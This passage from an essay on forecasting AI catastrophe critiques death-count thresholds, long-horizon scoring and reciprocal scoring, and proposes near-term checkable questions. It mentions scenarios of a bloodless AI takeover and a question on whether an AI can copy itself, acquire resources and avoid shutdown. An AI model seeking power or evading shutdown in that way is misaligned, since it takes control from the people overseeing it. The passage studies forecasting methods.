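Counting 10 threatening inventions in history gives an estimate of 4.5%, while dividing them more finely and counting 80 gives 0.6%. The difference comes from how the inventions are counted, not from anything about AI. Freitas-Groff acknowledges this and offers the figures as a starting point to adjust. They are mainly useful as arguments against certainty, since only a very selective choice of precedents would lead to either no risk or near-certain doom.

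### What the five-year rule misses

The rule that 10% of people must die within five years has a sensible purpose. Without a time limit, a long fall in birth rates could count as a catastrophe. But it also excludes some enormous disasters. Suppose that a harm kills a fixed fraction $h$ of the people alive each year. After $n$ years, ignoring births and other deaths, the share killed is

$$1 - (1 - h)^n$$

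| Killed each year | After 5 years | After 20 years | Time to kill half | Counts as a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 69 years | Never |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33% | 34 years | Never |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 23 years | Yes |

If 1% of the population died each year, about 1.5 billion of today's 8.3 billion people would be dead after 20 years, but a forecaster who had predicted no catastrophe would still be right. The death rate would have to reach about 2.1% a year to count as a catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* expresses doubt that anything in recorded history clearly meets the definition. The Black Death's toll in Europe might have come close, but only about a fifth of the world's people lived there.

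Metaculus's version is stricter still because it measures the fall in population, so births offset deaths. The world's population grows by a little under 1% a year. A harm that killed an extra 1% of people a year would hardly change the total if birth rates stayed the same, and it would have to kill about 3% a year to meet the threshold.

The rule also treats all outcomes above the threshold alike. A war that killed a tenth of humanity in an afternoon and a famine that did so over five years would both count as "yes", although people could do a great deal about the famine. Asking forecasters when AI would have killed 1% of people and when it would have killed 10% would be more informative, because the gap between the two dates would be a forecast of speed.

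Forecasts based on deaths would not count a takeover in which nobody dies, such as the ten prosperous years under AI rule described earlier. Some other questions come closer to covering this. The Delphi study includes irreversible authoritarian rule, but puts it in the same category as a $100 billion loss. Rosenberg and colleagues' question about AI displacing humans covers loss of influence directly, but a participant who gives an early date may welcome that outcome. In the ninth wave of the expert panel, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that rapid AI progress would leave two more of the eight largest economies that are now democracies under authoritarian government by 2040, though those governments could be run entirely by humans.

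### Forecasts that come due too late

Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, but they can't get that feedback on questions about 2100, and no one would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction. Financial rewards don't help much either, because forecasters are unlikely to collect them. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* guessed that Metaculus has a 6% chance of still existing in 2100 and that a typical user has a 1% chance of being alive then. Multiplying these gives about a 0.06% chance of receiving the reward.

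The tournament's organisers tried to get round this with "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. People who did well at it tended to expect less risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, whose opinions they may already have known. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot.

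Even waiting until 2100 might settle very little. Suppose the century ends without an AI catastrophe. The superforecasters had given that outcome 97.87% and the experts 88%, so the evidence would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only

$$\frac{0.9787}{0.88} \approx 1.11$$

Anyone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right would move from 50% to about 53%. A 2030 without a catastrophe would move them by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence and would favour the experts.

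Forecasts about the next year or two are easier to check, and people are reasonably good at some of them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on several tests of AI. On very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on a hacking test, where forecasters expected 62% and AI scored 82%.

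Carefully worded questions about deployment could be just as easy to check. In the ninth wave, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. A question about whether a government had blocked access to a model for safety reasons, before or after release, would have tested the same power to intervene.

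A few questions of this kind could show within two years how long the steps towards a catastrophe might take:

- How many days after training a new model does a leading company let it run AI research without human approval?
- In what share of welfare or visa cases does an AI decide without an official looking at the file?
- Has any chip factory or large power station run for a month with nobody on site?
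- How long did the world's stock of robots that can do general manual work take to double?

Each concerns an assumption that a scenario has to make. The one about power stations, for example, is relevant to how soon an AI could do without people.

The answers might not bring the two sides much closer on whether a catastrophe will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues tested dozens of questions that would resolve by 2030, and found that AI's near-term economic effects would hardly change participants' minds about existential catastrophe. The most useful question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Even learning the answer to that question would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.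 The participants were estimating whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, so the power station example is more useful for judging how quickly one could unfold.

Asking the same questions repeatedly would also help. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *#200*, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute points out that economists have regularly surveyed forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and he wants similar records for existential risk. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that the expert panel has begun to repeat questions, with its eighth wave including one from the summer of 2025 about AI's overall impact.
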